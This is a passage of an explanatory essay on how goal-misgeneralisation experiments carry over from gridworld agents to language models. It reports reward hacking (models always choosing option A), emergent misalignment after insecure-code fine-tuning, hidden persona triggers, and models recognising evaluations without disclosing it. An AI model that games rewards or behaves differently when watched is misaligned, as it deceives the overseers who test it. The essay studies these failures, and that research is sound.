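The software around a model also affects its score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games that demand more than navigation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in September 2026 with the standard harness, the program that connects the model to the game and lets it carry notes forward. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness. About five weeks earlier,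 OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar jump for GPT-5.6, using one setting that kept the model's earlier reasoning available and another that condensed long histories.

When the agent is a language model, the grid procedure for separating goals from competence therefore needs a preliminary test in grids where the intended goal and the proxy coincide. This test should use the same harness, memory settings and step limit as the real one. If the agent fails it, its failures in grids where the goal and the proxy differ are weak evidence about its goal.

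### Gopher's redundant questions

Shah and colleagues moved the design from grids to language in 2022. They prompted Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, with ten worked dialogues. In each one, a user asks a computer to evaluate an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as j + o − 6, and the computer asks for their values before answering. The dialogues were therefore consistent with both "ask for whatever you need, then answer" and "ask at least one question, then answer".

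The test expressions had between zero and three unknowns, with 100 randomly generated prompts for each number. Gopher generally asked one question when there was one unknown and three when there were three, which rules out a third possibility, that it had learned to ask exactly two questions. But when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked, "What's 6?" After the user replied "6", it gave the right answer.

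Gopher picked up the pattern from ten example dialogues in its prompt, and this was its only "training", with no change to its weights. The prompt also described the task in words, including the case of expressions with no unknowns, but Shah and colleagues still saw redundant questions. The written instructions had not removed the ambiguity in the examples. Gopher is long out of date, and its result is now useful mainly as an early demonstration that goal misgeneralisation can occur without a maze or reinforcement learning.

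Their other language example is harder to classify. InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave a user detailed advice on shoplifting. Perhaps its training questions were mostly innocent, so that "be informative" worked as well as "be informative unless it does harm". But the people who rated its answers during training had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded harmful answers too. In that case the feedback was wrong and the model had generalised from it correctly. Shah and colleagues left the question open, though in a gridworld they could have checked the reward function to answer it.

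### When the right answer is always A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) describe the closest language-model counterpart to the cheese maze. They turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the correct answer at option A. They then used reinforcement learning to train ten models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with one reward for choosing the correct option and another for using the right format. Every reward was accurate, but a model could earn the full reward for correctness either by solving the problems or by always choosing A. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same questions with the options shuffled.

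On 135 new questions with shuffled options, the effect of the biased training varied widely between models. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and scored 26%, compared with 67% after the shuffled training. Llama 3.1-8B scored 31%, compared with 82% after the shuffled training. If always choosing A scores about 25%, the two models kept only about 2% and 11% of their advantage over that baseline. The larger Qwen models stayed accurate.

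Size alone doesn't explain which models avoided the shortcut of choosing A. Llama 3.1-8B collapsed into it despite being good at the problems, which should have left it little to gain. The training schedule may also have encouraged the shortcut, because in the first stage the models had to answer with a letter alone, and choosing A is easier than solving a multi-step problem without writing anything down.

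Competence is easier to check in language models than in a maze mouse because the models can write out their reasoning. Mishra and colleagues had them do this before choosing, and could see whether the reasoning reached the right number even when the choice was wrong. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, this happened on 29% of all questions according to an automatic check of the final number, and on 43% according to a language model acting as judge. The model got about 74% of the questions wrong, so its reasoning had found the right answer in between 39% and 58% of its failures, which shows that it could still do much of the mathematics even though it chose A.

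The habit of choosing A spread beyond mathematics. On 50 questions about subjects such as biology and management, the same model's average rate of choosing A rose from 27% to 77%. The researchers also asked it to choose between a harmful option and honest work, and sampled its answer 50 times with the options in each order. It chose the harmful option 84% of the time when that was A and never when it was B. Swapping the options served the same purpose as the permeable wall in CoinRun. Without the swap, the 84% result would have looked like a change in the model's values.

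Another 200 training steps with shuffled options almost completely removed the habit of choosing A in some models. The habit persisted in others, most visibly outside mathematics, where two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A about 84% of the time. The maze agents that trained on two goals in turn also kept some of their first preference.

### A stray phrase in real training data

*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traces a coincidence that arose by accident, unlike the one Mishra and colleagues built on purpose. Tülu 3, an openly documented language model, tends to add "I hope it is correct" when it answers two-part mathematics problems. The phrase came from a subset of its fine-tuning data, where it accompanied such problems.

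The researchers retrained the model with different amounts of this data, with and without the phrase. When they removed the phrase everywhere, the model never used it, so the habit did not come from earlier training on general text. Changing the balance between the two kinds of example changed how often the phrase appeared. Gridworld researchers run the same experiment when they vary α, the share of distinguishing levels, but here the coincidence was already in data that developers had used. The phrase is harmless and hardly a goal, but the experiment shows that the method works on a model that nobody had designed to fail.

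### From insecure code to broad misalignment

Some fine-tuning produces much stranger generalisations. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw without warning of it. The model then gave harmful or malicious answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The newer GPT-4.1, fine-tuned the same way, gave such answers about half the time. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

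The broad misalignment that follows fine-tuning on insecure code resembles the grid results in that "write code with security flaws" and "act like someone who wants to harm the user" fit every training example equally well. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyses the data as a task and a malicious persona that fine-tuning cannot distinguish. Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same flawed code but had the user ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Those examples fit a helpful persona, and the models did not become broadly misaligned in the standard tests.

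But this experiment trained models directly on bad behaviour, so the feedback was incorrect by a developer's ordinary standards. A mouse that learns to go to the corner, by contrast, has only ever earned rewards for reaching cheese. The researchers were surprised by how far the models' bad behaviour spread.

It is also hard to name a goal that the models pursue. Betley and colleagues distinguish emergent misalignment from goal misgeneralisation because the harmful behaviour is diffuse and has no specific aim. Shah and colleagues' third requirement for goal misgeneralisation, a near-optimal score on some non-trivial task, supports this distinction. A mouse that walks to the corner from all over the maze meets the requirement, but a model that gives an alarming answer one time in five does not. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) nevertheless groups the two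 together as unintended generalisation. Both views are reasonable, since the grouping is based on the cause and the distinction on the resulting behaviour. Emergent misalignment still leaves experimenters without a single proxy to score.

### Misalignment that depends on context

If a coincidence in the data causes the problem, adding examples without that coincidence should help. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested this by mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The mixture seemed to work on the standard questions, where GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of its fine-tuning data was insecure code.

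The researchers then asked the same questions but requested the answers as Python strings, which made the prompts look more like the coding data. The rate of misaligned answers rose to 22% for a model whose data was only 20% insecure code, and some misalignment remained when the share was 5%. The ordinary conversations had taught the model to behave well in ordinary conversations but left its behaviour in code-like contexts largely unchanged.

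The pattern is easier to see in a dataset of recipes that contained poison exactly when the dish contained fish. GPT-4o trained on a mix with 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers changed "road trip" to "fishing trip" in the prompt "I feel bored on a road trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

Mini and colleagues' mouse similarly pursued the cheese or the corner depending on where the cheese was, and mapping its success by cheese position revealed blind spots that an average would have hidden. In the language models, the average also hid differences between questions. The overall rate of misaligned answers under the coding prompt rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but on some questions it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three shares to check that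 this wasn't noise.

Training on good examples afterwards left less misalignment. A GPT-4o model trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions in the coding format, about ten times its rate on the standard questions.

### Does a designed failure tell us anything about frequency?

Nearly all of these experimenters arranged the coincidence themselves, so their results, like those from the tuned grid games, show that a failure can happen but not how often it does. Cases that arose by accident partly answer this objection. Besides Tülu 3's stray phrase, *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) describes language models that associate sentence structures with particular subject areas after many rounds of ordinary training. But researchers report only the accidents they happen to notice, so these cases aren't a random sample either.

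The objection holds against using a maze to estimate how many deployed models have wrong goals. It is much weaker against comparisons within an experiment. Mishra and colleagues cannot say how often real training data contains a coincidence as perfect as theirs, but they can say that it led Qwen2.5-1.5B to misgeneralise and did not do so for larger models of the same family.

### Agents that start with concepts

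A language model already has some representation of correct answers, honesty and what people usually want, whereas the network controlling a maze mouse has to learn to recognise cheese from scratch. A developer can also explain the task to a language model. These differences might make the intended goal much easier for a language model to learn than for a grid agent.

The evidence suggests that such knowledge helps but isn't enough. Gopher had a description of its task and still asked what 6 was. Qwen2.5-1.5B often worked out the right answer and then chose another. But stating a legitimate purpose for insecure code changed what models learned from it, and no maze agent could have responded to a stated purpose.

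Earlier training also supplies new proxies. A grid agent can't associate keys with progress in video games unless its own training taught it to, and it has no malicious persona to adopt. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), the effect of the same insecure-code fine-tuning depended on how far the language model had got in its initial training. Some saved versions of the model became more misaligned, and others became slightly safer.

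Grid researchers can study part of this problem by giving their agents prior training. Brown and Young designed their two-stage experiments partly because developers train frontier models in several stages, some of which aim to shape the model's values. But training an agent to seek shapes in two stages is a very limited substitute for training on a trillion words of text, and nobody has tested Brown and Young's equations on a language model.

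### Open-ended tasks have no list of levels

An experimenter can put the cheese on every free square of a maze, but no one can list every situation that a general assistant will meet. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI scheduler that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurant tables for a user called Alice and her friends. The goals "book a restaurant" and "arrange the kind of meeting Alice wants" had always coincided, and a developer would have had to think of a pandemic to separate them. Many other conditions also stay fixed throughout training, and most seem too obvious to vary.

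Even a known risk can have unexpected triggers. Dubiński and colleagues tried to suppress an unwanted persona by adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during fine-tuning, so that the model would associate the persona with the instruction and not adopt it otherwise. This mostly worked, but the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", could also bring the persona back. A tester listing plausible triggers might well have left that one out.

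Developers may not need a complete list of misleading cues, because training on some could help with others. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested this with models that answer questions about images. Fine-tuning on a varied set of misleading cues improved accuracy on cues that the models had not trained on, but reduced accuracy on images without misleading cues. Adding ordinary images to the training set recovered much of that loss but gave up some of the original gain. The result is encouraging, but it concerns mistakes about images rather than goals.

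Shah and colleagues also suggest keeping several models that all fit the training data and asking a person whenever the models disagree. This could flag an unusual situation that no one had listed. But it fails if the models all make the same mistake, as ten schedulers that had all learned to book restaurants would. If the models are very varied and the system acts only when they all agree, it may ask for help so often that it becomes useless.

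### Retraining costs too much

Finding the one striking outlier among 512 maze agents took hundreds of training runs, and nobody can train a frontier model from scratch that many times.

Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, and researchers often repeat it with different seeds. Mishra and colleagues used three seeds, and Dubiński and colleagues used between three and ten in the experiments described here. The repeats showed variation that a single run would have missed. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the models that Dubiński and colleagues had fine-tuned in the same way never claimed to be Hitler, the persona in question, while others did so up to 90% of the time.

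Three or even ten training runs can still miss common behaviours. A behaviour that appears in 63% of runs has a 5% chance of being absent from all three, and one that appears in 26% of runs has the same chance of being absent from all ten. The repeated runs also start from the same pretrained model, so they leave out any variation from pretraining, which the experiment with saved versions suggests could be large.

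When a developer is deciding whether to release a model, testing that model thoroughly matters more than knowing how others trained with the same recipe would have behaved, because only that model will go to the public. But testing one model doesn't help predict whether the same recipe will be safe next time.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may recognise that it is in a test, whereas the mouse responds to the walls and the cheese and cannot work out why someone moved them. *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%.

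The grid method relies on test levels where the intended goal and the proxy lead to different behaviour, so a model that can recognise tests is a serious problem for it. "Behave well when someone is testing you" is a proxy for "behave well", and the two lead to the same behaviour in every test the model recognises, so more tests of that kind cannot separate them.

A model may recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. But Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that suppressing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding it reduced such behaviour. These interventions resemble making the coin invisible, since they are meant to change only what the agent can detect. They are harder to trust than hiding a coin, because the experimenter can't be sure that nothing else in the model has changed.

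Developers can also watch models in real use, often with a second language model that reads the first one's actions and reasoning. However, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that several of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

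The risk that a model will behave differently because it recognises a test is smaller for simple habits. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A even when it was obviously being tested. Findings about crude proxies like this one probably carry over best, but they are least informative about a capable model that behaves differently when watched.

### Methods and mechanisms travel better than numbers

The methods have already moved from grids to language models, as the work of Mishra and colleagues and Dubiński and colleagues shows.

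| What the experimenter wants to know | In a grid game | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Which goal does the agent follow? | Move the cheese out of the corner | Shuffle the answer options |
| Is it still competent? | Score it on reaching the corner | Check whether its written reasoning finds the right answer |
| Which proxy did it learn? | Let it run through the end wall | Swap the harmful and honest options |
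| Did this training cause the behaviour? | Train another agent with the cheese in random places | Train another model on the same questions in shuffled order |
| Was the run unusual? | Train again with new seeds | Fine-tune again with new seeds |

The general mechanism should transfer too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that training can accept a proxy-following policy when few levels penalise it. Their theorem doesn't depend on mazes or on a particular network, so questions can take the place of levels. When the answer is always A, no question distinguishes answering correctly from always choosing A, so always choosing A is exactly optimal. The theorem shows only that such a policy is acceptable, which is consistent with some models learning it and others not.

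There is less evidence for the more specific mechanism in Brown and Young's model, where a feature that already earns the reward slows the learning of another. The lingering preference for A is consistent with this mechanism, but it could also have other explanations, such as too little retraining. A direct test would be to fine-tune one language model on two partly overlapping cues, in both orders, and compare the results with the predictions of Brown and Young's model.

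The thresholds from these games should not transfer to large language models. It took about 10% distinguishing levels to correct agents in the corner maze but only 1% in the dish game, although both were small games with the same algorithm. Fine-tuning gives equally unstable figures. Betley and colleagues cite research by Wang and colleagues in which emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the data was insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues found almost no emergent misalignment at 90% with the standard questions, but plenty at 20% with the coding format. A developer who took any of these percentages as a safe limit would be relying on results from a different model and different test questions.

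Particular preferences are even less likely to carry over. A maze agent's preference for crosses over diamonds depends on how a small convolutional network processes coloured shapes, and there is no reason to expect a language model to share it. Language models don't reliably share preferences with one another either. After fine-tuning on insecure code requested for educational purposes, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions had a similar educational framing, while GPT-4o, trained on the same data and asked questions with the same framing, did so 0.3% of the time.
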